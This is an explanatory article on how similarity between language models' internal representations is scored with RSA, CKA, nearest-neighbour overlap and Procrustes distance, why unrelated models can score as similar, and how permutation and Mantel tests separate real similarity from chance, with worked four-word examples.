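# Significance tests and model diversity in small studies of language model representations

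## What is compared when two models' representations are called similar?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. It turns its input into long lists of numbers, and each of its layers computes new lists from the previous ones. The numbers at a layer are called activations, and the vector of activations that an input produces there is the model's *representation* of that input at that layer. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside such networks, often ask whether two models represent the same things in the same way.

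*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) describes the usual two-step procedure. The researcher runs the same prompts through both models and saves the resulting vectors, then computes a single similarity score from them. Many studies use a few dozen prompts and one or a few models, and report the score as a finding. How much weight the score deserves depends on how high it would have been by chance, which significance tests can estimate, and on whether other models would give a similar score, which researchers can check by including more kinds of models.

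In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) gave six models colour descriptions such as "dark green". At every layer, they compared the arrangement of the colours inside the model with their arrangement in CIE–LAB, a colour space whose distances approximate the differences people see. They also compared the arrangements that different languages produce within one model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match with CIE–LAB ranged from 0.0 to 0.2, and the match between languages from 0.15 to 0.7. Without knowing what unrelated data would have scored, we can't tell whether 0.2 indicates a faint resemblance or none at all.

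### Why the vectors cannot be compared directly

As Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) note in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, a dimension in one network has no counterpart in another. Subtracting one model's vector for "cat" from another's is therefore of little use as a comparison. It is impossible if the models differ in width, the number of dimensions of a representation, and the models of Loyola and colleagues range in width from 2,048 to 3,584. Even when the widths are equal, which unit ends up doing what is an accident of training. Suppose a layer has two units and represents "cat" as (3, 1). If we swap the units, along with the weights that lead into and out of them, the network computes exactly what it did before, but "cat" is now (1, 3).

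Neuroscientists faced this problem earlier. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, wanted to test computational models against brain recordings, but didn't know which unit of a model corresponded to which recorded cell or patch of brain tissue. So they compared relations between items. Each system has its own distances between "cat" and "dog" and between "cat" and "car", and these distances can be compared across systems whose coordinates don't correspond.

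One could instead look for a mapping from one space to the other. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) does this, and counts two representations as the same if any invertible linear transformation turns one into the other. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proved that this criterion is too loose for small samples. Once the width reaches the number of inputs, n, any score unaffected by such transformations gives the same value for every representation whose n vectors are linearly independent. With 40 prompts and a width of 4,096, such a score therefore cannot distinguish between these representations.

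### Four scores

*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) starts from a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM), the table of distances between every pair of items in one model. With n items there are m = n(n − 1)/2 distinct pairs. If dᴬ and dᴮ list the distances for models A and B in the same order, then

RSA(A, B) = ρ(dᴬ, dᴮ),

where ρ is usually Spearman's rank correlation. It replaces each distance by its rank and, when there are no ties, equals 1 − 6Σδ² / (m(m² − 1)), with δ the difference between a pair's rank in A and its rank in B. It runs from −1 to 1. The analyst still has to choose the distance.

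*Linear centered kernel alignment* (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues brought to neural networks, uses inner products in place of distances. Subtract the average representation from every item in each model, and let Kᵢⱼ be the inner product of items i and j in model A and Lᵢⱼ the same in model B. Then

CKA(A, B) = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²).

This is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, each treated as one long vector, and it lies between 0 and 1. Kornblith and colleagues showed that the numerator equals the sum of squared inner products between every unit of one model and every unit of the other, so a score built from relations among items also measures how strongly the two models' units covary.

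*Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap* (mKNN) keeps only the question of who is near whom. Let Nᴬ(i) be the k items nearest to item i in model A, and Nᴮ(i) the k nearest in model B:

mKNN(A, B) = (1/n) Σᵢ |Nᴬ(i) ∩ Nᴮ(i)| / k.

A score of 1 means that every item has the same k neighbours in both models, and a score of 0 means that no item has any neighbours in common between them. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) used this score with k = 10 to argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that models are converging.

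*Procrustes distance* compares the two clouds of points directly. It rotates and reflects one cloud, without stretching it, until it lies as close as possible to the other. The result is the distance that remains, so a low value means the representations are similar. Models of unequal width first need a common number of dimensions, and most analysts also centre both clouds and scale them to the same overall size.

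### A worked example

Two hypothetical models each represent four words: "cat", "dog" and the names of two vehicles. Both models group the animals together and the vehicles together, but the animal closer to the vehicles is the cat in model A and the dog in model B.

| Pair | Distance in A | Rank in A | Distance in B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat–dog | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| car–truck | 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
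| cat–car | 7 | 3 | 10 | 6 |
| cat–truck | 8 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| dog–car | 9 | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| dog–truck | 10 | 6 | 7 | 3 |

For RSA, the rank differences, ignoring sign, are 0, 0, 3, 1, 1 and 3. Their squares add up to 20, so ρ = 1 − 120/210 = 0.43.

With k = 1, the mKNN score is 1 because every word has the same nearest neighbour in both models. With k = 2, it falls to 0.5 because every word's second-nearest neighbour differs between the models. For "cat", it is "car" in A but "truck" in B. With k = 3, the score must be 1 again because each word has only three possible neighbours. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) notes that the score also moves towards 1 in real data as k approaches the number of items.

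CKA needs inner products, which can be recovered from these distances if they are ordinary straight-line distances. This involves squaring every distance in the full four-by-four table (including the zeros on the diagonal), then subtracting the row mean and column mean from each cell, adding the mean of the whole table, and multiplying the result by −½. For cat and dog in model A, that gives −½(16 − 32.25 − 49.25 + 41.875) = 11.8. The inner products from all sixteen cells of both tables give a numerator of about 3,862 and a denominator of about 4,584, so CKA is 0.84.

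The same pair of tables therefore gives scores of 0.43, 0.84 and 1 (or 0.5 instead of 1 with a different k), all correctly calculated. CKA is high, at 0.84, because about three quarters of the spread in each model lies along the contrast between animals and vehicles, which the two models share. RSA is lower, at 0.43, because four of the six pairs join an animal to a vehicle, and the order of those four in one model is the reverse of their order in the other.

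### What the scores leave out, and why they disagree

Rotating a whole cloud of points does not change CKA, mKNN or Procrustes distance, nor does it change RSA when the analyst uses Euclidean or cosine distance. RSA can change slightly with correlation distance, which *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) uses on sentence representations, because this distance first subtracts each vector's mean over its dimensions. Doubling every coordinate does not change RSA, CKA or mKNN, but it changes Procrustes distance unless the analyst has first scaled both clouds to the same size.

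The larger differences concern distance. mKNN depends only on which points are in each neighbourhood, so rearranging the points outside it would not change the score. RSA with rank correlation depends on the order of all the distances, while CKA and Procrustes depend on their sizes. Whether distant pairs should count depends on the purpose of the comparison. Huh and colleagues found only a very weak trend when they first tried CKA, and switched to a nearest-neighbour score partly because the exact similarity of an orange to Bill Gates may not matter. That argument is reasonable, but they chose the score after seeing the CKA result.

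CKA and Procrustes disagree for a different reason. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out that CKA adds up the squared strengths of the directions that two representations share, while Procrustes adds up the strengths themselves. A shared direction of strength 10 therefore counts 100 times as much as one of strength 1 in CKA, but 10 times as much in Procrustes. The paper also proves that a linear CKA close to 1 implies a low Procrustes error (after the best rescaling), so the two measures disagree in the middle of the range, where most reported scores lie.

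How much the choice of similarity measure matters depends on how different the models are. Khaous and Wisniewski ranked 27 representations of speech by how well each reproduces the known acoustic layout of vowels. The rankings by RSA, CKA and Procrustes correlated at 0.94 to 0.97. The correlations fell to between 0.78 and 0.91 for the sixteen representations that remained after excluding untrained networks and other controls, which are easy to tell from the rest.

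### Two older attempts to test the scores

Vowels are unusual because their layout is known in advance. For most data, there is no independent way to know how similar two representations are, so two earlier studies tried to provide one by building differences into the models. Their networks are small and old by today's standards, but the studies are still the standard references on how similarity scores behave.

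Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, worked mainly with BERT, a language model from 2018. They required a score to respond to changes that affect what a network can do, but not to changes that don't. In one test they deleted the principal components of a representation (the directions along which the items vary), starting with the smallest, and measured at each step how well a simple classifier could still read the sentiment of a sentence from what was left. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the average distance between networks that differ only in seed, the random starting point of training. For the last layer of BERT, CKA detected the change only after 97% of the components had been deleted, when the classifier's accuracy had dropped from 80% to 63% (guessing gives 50%). Procrustes distance detected it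 at about 85%, when accuracy was 70%. A weighted form of CCA detected it at only about 55%, but failed the opposite test, because it put the seventh layers of two BERT models with different seeds further apart than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model.

Ding and colleagues then correlated each score with measured differences in behaviour across many sets of models. Averaged over the language tests, the rank correlations were 0.58 for Procrustes, 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for weighted CCA, too close to rank the three scores. On the hardest test, which used accuracy on unfamiliar numerical reasoning problems, no score's correlation exceeded 0.12. They reported bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, for only one of their language comparisons. In two others, many of the representations came from the same few training runs, so they judged that any p-value assuming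 independence would be invalid.

The ReSi benchmark (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to 24 scores, 14 architectures and seven datasets of text, images and graphs. Four of its six tests use groups of models that the researchers deliberately made different. In one, they trained each group on labels scrambled to a different degree, then checked whether a score rated models from the same group as more alike than models from different groups. In another, the groups differed in to what extent the training data contained a feature that gives away the correct label. For BERT on film-review sentences, CKA scored 0.59 on the scrambled-label test and 0.38 on the giveaway-feature test, where 1 means perfect separation. Jaccard similarity, a close relative of mKNN, did better on the second test, scoring 0.35 and 0.64.

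No similarity score was best overall. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. The results also depended on how the researchers prepared the data. On the scrambled-label test, Procrustes distance scored 0.86 at separating the BERT groups when they only centred the representations, and 0.49 when they also scaled them to equal size. Klabunde and colleagues recommend CKA or the related distance correlation for language models, which is sensible as a default, but their largest language model had 1.7 billion parameters and they examined only final layers.

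### What a test adds to a score

These benchmarks help in choosing a score but don't show whether a particular value, such as the 0.43 above, is more than luck. Judging that requires four more concepts. The *null hypothesis* is an account of the data in which the effect of interest is absent. For similarity scores, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) defines it as the absence of any connection between the two sets of representations beyond the properties each has on its own, so that changing which item in one model is paired with which item in the other would make no difference. The *p-value* is the probability of a score at least as high as the observed one if the null hypothesis, and every other assumption behind the calculation, were true. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, a misreading listed first among the 25 in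 *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016). The *effect size* is how large the effect is, here the score itself or its excess over chance. A 95% *confidence interval* is a range of effect sizes from a procedure that, over many valid uses, captures the true value 95% of the time. The p-value and the effect size cannot replace each other, because a trivial similarity can have a tiny p-value when there are thousands of items, and a strong one can miss the customary 0.05 threshold when there are only ten.

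### Three ways for a study to be small

Some recent studies report intervals and significance tests with their similarity scores. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), for example, gives CKA averages over 14 language models with bootstrap intervals and permutation tests, which use shuffling to estimate the distribution of scores expected by chance. But a p-value or an interval accounts only for the kind of variation included in its calculation, and a study of representations can have too few items, models or analyses.

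When two models are compared on only a few items, it is uncertain whether they are similar at all and whether the similarity would hold for other prompts. Thirty prompts give 435 distances, but each prompt is used in 29 of them, so one odd prompt affects all 29. The score is also coarse when there are very few items. Rank correlation over five items can change only in steps of about 0.012, and Khaous and Wisniewski found four models tied on exactly the same value.

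Testing only a few models does not weaken the result for those models, but it does make it harder to generalise to others. If a researcher compares one Llama model with one Qwen model on ten thousand prompts, the confidence interval may be very narrow, but it applies only to that pair. A claim about language models in general also covers models the researcher never ran, and adding prompts does not add models to the sample. Counting pairs also exaggerates the evidence, since the 91 pairs in *Convergence Without Understanding* come from only 14 models.

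A finding from a single analysis pipeline may reflect the procedure rather than the models. Researchers have to choose the layer, the distance, the score, and a way to reduce a sentence of many tokens (the word fragments a model reads) to one vector, and they usually report only one combination. Khaous and Wisniewski cite a well-known case from brain imaging, in which seventy teams tested nine hypotheses on the same data. No two teams analysed the data in the same way, and their findings differed. Representation studies can also depend on such choices. When Huh and colleagues compared language models with vision models, they averaged each caption's representation over all its tokens and found alignment. Using only the last token, an equally ordinary choice, showed no strong signal.

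## Why can two unrelated representations score as similar?

In the worked example, the CKA between the two four-word models was 0.84. There are 24 ways to match the words in one model to the words in the other, and only one is correct. Averaging each score over all 24 gives the score to expect from a random matching.

| Score | Correct matching | Average over all 24 matchings |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.43 | 0 |
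| CKA | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| mKNN, k = 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| mKNN, k = 2 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| mKNN, k = 3 | 1 | 1 |

Random matching produces more than half of the observed CKA score, and the observed mKNN score for k = 2 is below its chance level. Only RSA averages zero under random matching. Chance similarity can be a much worse problem with real models, because the chance level of CKA also rises with width.

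### How width raises CKA

Linear CKA is the sum of squared covariances between the units of A and those of B, divided by the geometric mean of the corresponding sums within A and within B. Suppose that A and B are unrelated, that both models have width d, and that the data are isotropic (every unit has variance 1 and the units within a model are uncorrelated).

The true covariance between a unit of A and a unit of B is then zero, but the covariance measured on n items differs from zero by chance, and its expected square is 1/(n − 1). There are d² such pairs, so the expected numerator is d²/(n − 1). This is the equal-width case of the result that Gröger and colleagues prove as the starting point of their argument.

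Within one model, d of the covariances are a unit's covariance with itself, which is about 1, and these add up to about d. The others are chance covariances again, and contribute about d²/(n − 1). Dividing the numerator by this total gives

CKA by chance ≈ [d²/(n − 1)] / [d + d²/(n − 1)] = d/(d + n − 1).

For a width of 4,096, this is 0.98 with 100 items and 0.80 with 1,000. It falls to 0.5 with about 4,100 items.

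Two unrelated representations can score as similar because their tables of inner products between items both have a large diagonal and small entries everywhere else, however we match one model's items to the other's. At a width of 4,096, an item's inner product with itself is about 4,096, while its inner product with an unrelated item is typically about 64 (the square root of the width). With 100 items, the diagonal accounts for about 98% of each table's sum of squares.

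Real similarity is also harder to detect at large widths. Gröger and colleagues prove that when two models share part of their signal and the number of items is fixed, the measured CKA approaches 1 as width grows, whatever the true value. With 100 items and a width of 4,096, the approximation above gives a measured CKA of about 0.982 if the true value is 0.25, against 0.976 for unrelated models. Almost the whole range from unrelated to identical falls between 0.976 and 1.

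### Why the chance level is lower for real representations

Real representations are anisotropic, with most of their variance in a few directions. CKA depends on how many such directions there are, which is usually measured by the participation ratio, or effective dimension. This is the square of the sum of the variances along the principal components, divided by the sum of the squared variances. It equals r when the variance is spread equally over r directions, and is close to 1 when nearly all the variance is in one direction.

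Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average of CKA over all matchings of the items:

average CKA = √(PRᴬ · PRᴮ) / (n − 1),

where PRᴬ and PRᴮ are the effective dimensions of the two models on these n items. The proof is short. Averaged over all matchings, the centred table of inner products L has one value everywhere on its diagonal and another everywhere else. The inner product of K with this averaged table is the product of the two diagonals' sums, divided by n − 1, and dividing by the usual CKA denominator gives the formula. In the four-word example both effective dimensions are 1.53, and 1.53/3 is the 0.51 in the table above.

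The effective dimension can be very small. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, examined 21 language models of up to 14 billion parameters. In Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B, two principal components held 98% of the variance at the layer where one of their measures showed the most sharing between languages. The effective dimension there cannot be much above 2, so with 30 prompts the chance level of CKA between two such layers would be at most about 0.07, whereas the isotropic formula would give 0.99. But in OPT-6.7B, an older model trained mainly on English, it took 3,477 components to account for 98% of the variance. Researchers therefore have to calculate the chance level from the representations themselves rather than from the model's width.

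Width still matters in practice because wider models tend to have more effective dimensions. Gröger and colleagues compared the last layers of image models from two families, using the same 1,024 images for every pair. The similarity score that shuffled data rarely exceeded rose with the combined width of the two models (correlation 0.88).

### The chance levels of mKNN and RSA

Under a random matching, the expected mKNN score does not depend on width. Each of the other n − 1 items is equally likely to be among an item's k nearest neighbours in model B, so any one of the item's k nearest neighbours in model A has a k/(n − 1) chance of being among them. This is also the expected score, provided only that ties between distances are absent or broken at random.

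| Items | CKA, isotropic, width 4,096 | CKA, effective dimension 20 | mKNN, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.29 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

With 30 prompts and the customary k = 10, unrelated models would have an mKNN overlap of about a third. People often treat the score as safe because its chance level is close to zero with a thousand items.

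The average RSA score over all matchings is exactly zero. RSA leaves out the diagonal, where every distance is zero, and a random matching makes all the remaining distances equal on average, which leaves no variation to correlate. Gröger and colleagues list RSA on their project page among the scores that width inflates, but in their paper's simulations its chance level stays near zero.

A mean of zero does not make a single RSA value trustworthy, because individual matchings scatter around it. Let fᴬ be the share of the variance in model A's ranked distances that comes from some items being far from (or close to) everything else, and fᴮ the same for model B. Over all matchings, the variance of RSA is

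fᴬfᴮ/(n − 1) + 2(1 − fᴬ)(1 − fᴮ)/(n(n − 3)).

In the four-word example, both shares are 0.31 and the standard deviation is 0.52, so an RSA of 0.43 is unremarkable. With 30 prompts, the standard deviation is 0.05 if no prompt stands out in either model, but 0.10 if half of the variance comes from prompts that do. An analyst who treated the 435 distances between prompts as independent would get 0.05 in both cases. An RSA of 0.15 would then appear to be three standard deviations from zero when it might be only one and a half.

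### What simulations show

To check the theory, Gröger and colleagues generated pairs of unrelated random representations with 128 to 4,096 items and widths from 128 to 2,048. CKA rose with the ratio of width to items, approaching 0.8, while RSA and mKNN stayed below 0.1. Replacing the normal distribution with distributions that produce more extreme values made little difference. The average correlation from canonical correlation analysis was highest when the width was about equal to the number of items. Random representations are artificial, but their true similarity is known, which is never the case for two trained models.

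In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) compared a random table of 1,024 items and 1,024 units with other random tables of 10 to 250,000 units. They did this because brain scans often have far more measurements than images. They quote an approximation that extends the isotropic formula to unequal widths, and it implies that chance CKA rises from 0.07 to 0.71 over that range.

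They then compared two image-recognition networks with brain recordings of people looking at the same pictures. When they shuffled the recordings so that none matched its picture, CKA between the networks and the functional MRI data fell only slightly. CKA with data from magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields, did not fall at all. A researcher who saw only the unshuffled scores would have reported that both networks resemble the brain.

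### What debiased CKA corrects

Since the diagonal causes the inflation, the obvious remedy is to remove it. Debiased CKA does so with a formula from 2012. Set the diagonals of the two uncentred tables of inner products to zero, and let kᵢ and lᵢ be the totals of row i in each, and S and T the totals of the whole tables. Then compute

H(K, L) = [Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ + ST/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − (2/(n − 2)) Σᵢ kᵢlᵢ] / (n(n − 3)).

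The second and third terms do the centring. Debiased CKA is H(K, L) / √(H(K, K) · H(L, L)). It can be negative, and its average over all matchings is exactly zero. In the experiments of Murphy and colleagues, it stayed at zero for random and shuffled data. It was slightly positive for the real MRI data and zero for the magnetoencephalography data, so the apparent resemblance in the magnetoencephalography data was entirely due to chance. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) reports a debiased CKA of at most 0.00054 for shuffled pairs when 25,000 items are used.

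The correction does not remove the scatter in scores. Shi and colleagues show that the variance over all matchings of n items is 2/(n(n − 3)), so the standard deviation is 0.17 with 10 items, 0.05 with 30 and 0.014 with 100. With four items it is 0.71, and the four-word models have a debiased CKA of exactly 1 although they plainly differ. A small study therefore still needs a significance test after debiasing.

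Removing the diagonal also doesn't make the estimate unbiased when the representations really are similar. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists. The estimates of the numerator and the terms under the square root can each be right on average, but their ratio may not be. They study a squared distance that adds and subtracts the same terms, which does have an unbiased estimator. Unlike CKA, this distance changes when one model's activations are scaled up.

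A further bias arises when the recorded units are only a sample. H(K, K) compares a model with itself, so it includes each unit's product with itself, which makes the denominator too large and the score too low. According to Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, the expected score is roughly the true CKA divided by

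√[(1 + (γᴬ − 1)/Qᴬ)(1 + (γᴮ − 1)/Qᴮ)],

where Q is the number of recorded units and γ the effective dimension with unlimited data. With 200 units from each system and an effective dimension of 300, two perfectly aligned representations would score 0.40. Their own estimator also removes the products of a unit with itself.

That second correction is not always an improvement. When Gröger and colleagues planted a partial similarity in simulated data, the estimator of Chun and colleagues stayed near its maximum, far above ordinary debiased CKA. This is probably because it estimates similarity for a hypothetical, much larger population of units, in which noise specific to each unit averages out. Neuroscientists who record a few hundred cells may well want to know about that population. But interpretability researchers usually record every unit in a layer and want to know about that layer, so ordinary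 debiased CKA suits them better.

### When all the vectors point the same way

Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, can also be high for unrelated inputs. This is because many language models are *anisotropic*, meaning that their representations occupy a narrow cone. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) measures anisotropy by the average cosine between randomly paired inputs and by the length of the average vector divided by the average length of the vectors. Both measures are near 1 when the vectors lie in a narrow cone and near 0 when they spread evenly.

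Holmström and colleagues report average cosines between random pairs ranging from 0.86 to 0.99. *Lost in State Space* (2026) describes an extreme case in Mamba, a language model that summarises its input in a running state. The final states for ten sentences on topics such as cats, quantum mechanics and pizza had an average cosine of 0.9999. When the researchers instead averaged the same model's outputs over the tokens, the figure was 0.453. A cosine of 0.95 can therefore indicate that two prompts are similar in one representation but different in another.

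A shared direction can also change which inputs look most alike. Take four items at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and add 10 to every first coordinate. The first two items originally pointed in opposite directions, with a cosine of −1. Now they are at (11, 0) and (9, 0), and their cosine of 1 makes them the most similar pair. An RDM built from cosine distances would carry this error into RSA. Subtracting the average vector first restores the original four points.

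Linear CKA subtracts the mean from the data, and Euclidean distances are unaffected by a constant offset. Such an offset therefore cannot inflate CKA, although Holmström and colleagues suggest that the shared direction does. The few directions with very large variance are more likely to distort the score, because centring leaves them in place. At the layers where two components held nearly all the variance, a classifier restricted to those components identified a text's language only at chance level. A classifier given only the remaining directions was right 96 to 99% of the time. A score dominated by the two large components would miss almost all of this language information.

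Removing the dominant directions can help. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) tested this on nine text encoders in which a few directions dominated. Removing the top direction raised cosine similarity's average Spearman correlation from 0.324 to 0.364, and removing the top ten raised it to 0.417. Removing ten random directions did not have this effect. But a direction with large variance may also carry something the models really share, so removing it narrows what the comparison measures.

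## How does a permutation test tell similarity from chance?

The formulas above give a score's average over all matchings and, for RSA and debiased CKA, its spread. A permutation test estimates the whole chance distribution from the representations and works for any score. It has four steps.

1. Compute the score with every item in model A matched to the same item in model B.
2. Shuffle the items of model B, so that "cat" in A might now be paired with "truck" in B, and compute the score again.
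3. Repeat the second step with new random shuffles until there are K shuffled scores.
4. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as the original one. If there are b of them, p = (1 + b)/(K + 1).

If 11 of 999 shuffled scores are at least as high as the original, p is 12/1,000, or 0.012. Shuffling changes only the matching, so whatever each model's width, dominant directions and odd prompts add to the score by themselves, they also add to the shuffled scores. The test can reuse the saved activations without running either model again.

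Samiei, Jamalkhah and Soleymani Baghshah (2026), in *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts*, followed these steps with K = 1,000. They used CKA to test whether two artificial agents that had developed a code for describing images also represented the coded messages alike. They reported the mean and standard deviation of the shuffled scores as a chance baseline.

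The four-word example is small enough to check all 24 orderings. In eight of them, the two animals in one model are matched to the two animals or the two vehicles in the other. All eight, including the correct matching, give an RSA of at least 0.43, and the other sixteen give less, so p = 8/24 = 0.33. The CKA of 0.84 and the mKNN score of 1 (with k = 1) have the same p-value, because the same eight orderings score at least as high. The three scores are therefore equally weak evidence of similarity, even though they differ widely and the mKNN score is perfect.

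### Why the formula adds one

If the null hypothesis is true, the correct matching is no different from a random one, so the original score is equally likely to hold any rank among the K + 1 scores, apart from ties. With 999 shuffles, it has a 50 in 1,000 chance of being among the top 50. The p-value is the rank of the original score divided by K + 1, where the added one counts the original score itself. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that including the unshuffled ordering makes the test exact.

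The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/(K + 1), which is 0.005 with 199 shuffles and 0.001 with 999. Many researchers leave out the added 1 and report b/K, which can be zero. *Inferring exemplar discriminability in brain representations*, for example, gives the p-value for a test that shuffles the rows or columns of an RDM as the share of shuffled values above the observed one.

Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, worked out the cost of this mistake. If a researcher uses b/K and rejects the null hypothesis at a threshold α, the true false-positive rate is

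(⌊Kα⌋ + 1)/(K + 1),

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. At a threshold of 0.05, that is 9.5% with 20 shuffles and 5.1% with 1,000. The error is small for a single test with many shuffles, but serious when there are many tests, because a p-value of zero survives any correction for multiple testing. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes tested with 1,000 shuffles each, where about 30 genes would have p = 0 even if none had any effect. Comparing every layer of one 32-layer model with every layer of another takes 1,024 tests, so about one zero would be expected from unrelated models.

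### How many items and how many shuffles

The number of items also limits the p-value, whatever K is. Four items have 24 orderings, so p cannot fall below 1/24, or about 0.04, even if the two models are identical. Drawing 10,000 random shuffles would not help, since about one in 24 of them would restore the correct matching. Five items have 120 orderings, six have 720 and seven have 5,040. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, which introduces software for comparing RDMs, gives a minimum of seven items for this test, but the software requires 20 because its developers had not validated the procedure for very few items.

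When the orderings are few but still too many to list, random shuffles will sometimes repeat one another. The formula then gives a p-value that is slightly too high, which makes a false positive less likely. In an example from Phipson and Smyth, there are 252 distinct orderings and none of 100 random shuffles reaches the original score. The formula gives 0.0099, and the exact value is 0.0080.

More shuffles make the p-value more precise. If the p-value over all orderings is 0.05, an estimate of it has a standard error of about 0.015 with 199 shuffles and 0.007 with 999, so a borderline result can cross the significance threshold when the analyst draws new shuffles. But *More Permutations Do Not Always Increase Power* (Cha, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves that power, the probability of detecting a real effect, rises and falls in a sawtooth as the number of shuffles, K, grows. With 19 shuffles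 and a threshold of 0.05, the original score has to beat all 19 to be significant. With 38 it has to beat all 38, which is harder, and with 39 one shuffled score may equal or exceed it. For the usual thresholds α, power peaks where (K + 1)α is a whole number. This makes 999 shuffles a better choice than 1,000, though by the paper's bound the extra shuffle lowers power by at most 0.3 percentage points.

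### Why the distances are not independent

In RSA, the p-value that statistical software prints beside a correlation can't replace the shuffling, because it assumes that the distances are independent observations. As *Categorical representation from sound and sight in the ventral occipito-temporal cortex* explains, each distance depends on two response patterns, and each of those patterns also affects all its other distances. With 30 prompts, each of the 435 distances shares a prompt with 56 others.

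For the earlier RSA of 0.15 from 30 prompts, the ordinary one-sided p-value is about 0.001, but the correct one is about 0.06 if half of the variance in each model's ranked distances comes from prompts that stand out. Under that assumption, and if chance scores are roughly normally distributed, an ordinary test at the 5% level would give a false positive about 20% of the time with 30 prompts and about 32% with 100. The rate rises because the number of distances grows much faster than the number of prompts.

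The usual remedy is the *Mantel test*, which Nathan Mantel introduced in 1967 to detect clusters of cancer cases in space and time. It applies the permutation test described above to a table of distances. The analyst shuffles the items in one RDM, moving whole rows and columns together so that each item keeps all its distances. An unusual prompt is still unusual after the shuffle, but it is now paired with a different prompt in the other model. The spread of the shuffled scores therefore reflects the dependence between distances.

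Shuffling the individual distances would not work, because it breaks up the rows and treats the distances as independent again. Four words have six distances, which can be ordered in 720 ways. For two identical tables, this mistaken test would give a p-value of 1/720, or 0.0014, while the Mantel test gives 1/24. The smaller p-value overstates the evidence, because all six distances come from the same four words.

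The rule applies to any table of pairs. *Evaluating Time Awareness and Cross-modal Active Perception of Large Models* (2026) uses a Mantel test to check whether AI agents in a virtual escape room take similar paths when the objects they need are in similar places. *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (2026) compares tables of how similar eight people are to one another. The researchers shuffled the eight people, not the 28 pairs they form.

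### When prompts come in groups

The argument from ranks depends on *exchangeability*. Gröger and colleagues define it as follows: if the null hypothesis is true, shuffling the items of one model leaves the joint probability distribution of the data unchanged, or

P(A, B) = P(A, πB) for every ordering π.

Prompts drawn independently from the same population satisfy this condition. Prompts with a built-in structure that affects both models may not.

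*Dismantling the Mantel tests* (Guillot and Rousset, 2011) measured the Mantel test's false positive rate on the kind of data found in ecology, where nearby places tend to be alike. The study simulated two unrelated quantities at 50 sites on a map. When neighbouring sites had independent values, the test worked as it should. When both quantities varied most smoothly across the map, a test at the 5% level gave false positives 25 to 40% of the time, and up to 55% with 200 sites. A popular variant meant to control for geographic distance did little better. In a simulation based on a real survey of 196 places in Cameroon, it gave false positives 27.5% of the time.

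This happens because shuffling destroys the smooth structure as well as the matching. Two smooth maps can resemble each other over large areas by accident. Scrambling one of them removes that possibility, so the shuffled scores vary too little. The simple Mantel test remained valid if only one of the two quantities had this structure, but that is little help when comparing language models, since most of them respond to the same features of wording.

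Paraphrases are the clearest example. Suppose 30 prompts express ten facts in three ways each, and both models place the paraphrases of a fact closest together but otherwise arrange the facts in unrelated ways. The RSA score will average about 0.19, nearly four times the standard deviation that shuffling single prompts would give if no prompt stood out. The test correctly shows that the prompts are not randomly matched, but the models agree only in grouping paraphrases, so a researcher would be wrong to report that they organise the facts alike.

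Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles, which keep the dependence between items intact. There are two main kinds:

- *Between groups:* the three paraphrases of a fact move together and trade places with those of another fact. Every shuffled score then includes the 0.19 that comes from recognising paraphrases, and only further agreement can make the original score stand out. The groups must be of equal size. Otherwise the researcher can average each group into one vector and shuffle the averages.
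- *Within groups:* suppose three sentence templates are each filled with ten different names, and both models separate the templates. Shuffling the names within each template preserves that separation and tests for agreement about the names. If the same ten names appear in every template, the same shuffle has to apply to all three, because a name's representations in different templates are related.

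Either restriction reduces the number of orderings. Ten facts can still be ordered in 3.6 million ways, but three templates shuffled as whole groups can be ordered in only six, so p cannot be lower than 1/6, or about 0.17. The effective sample size for a claim about templates is three, even with hundreds of prompts.

Shuffling within groups changes the verdict on the four words completely. If the animals and the vehicles are the two groups, there are four orderings:

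| Words swapped in model B | RSA | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| None (correct matching) | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Car and truck | 0.54 | 0.87 |
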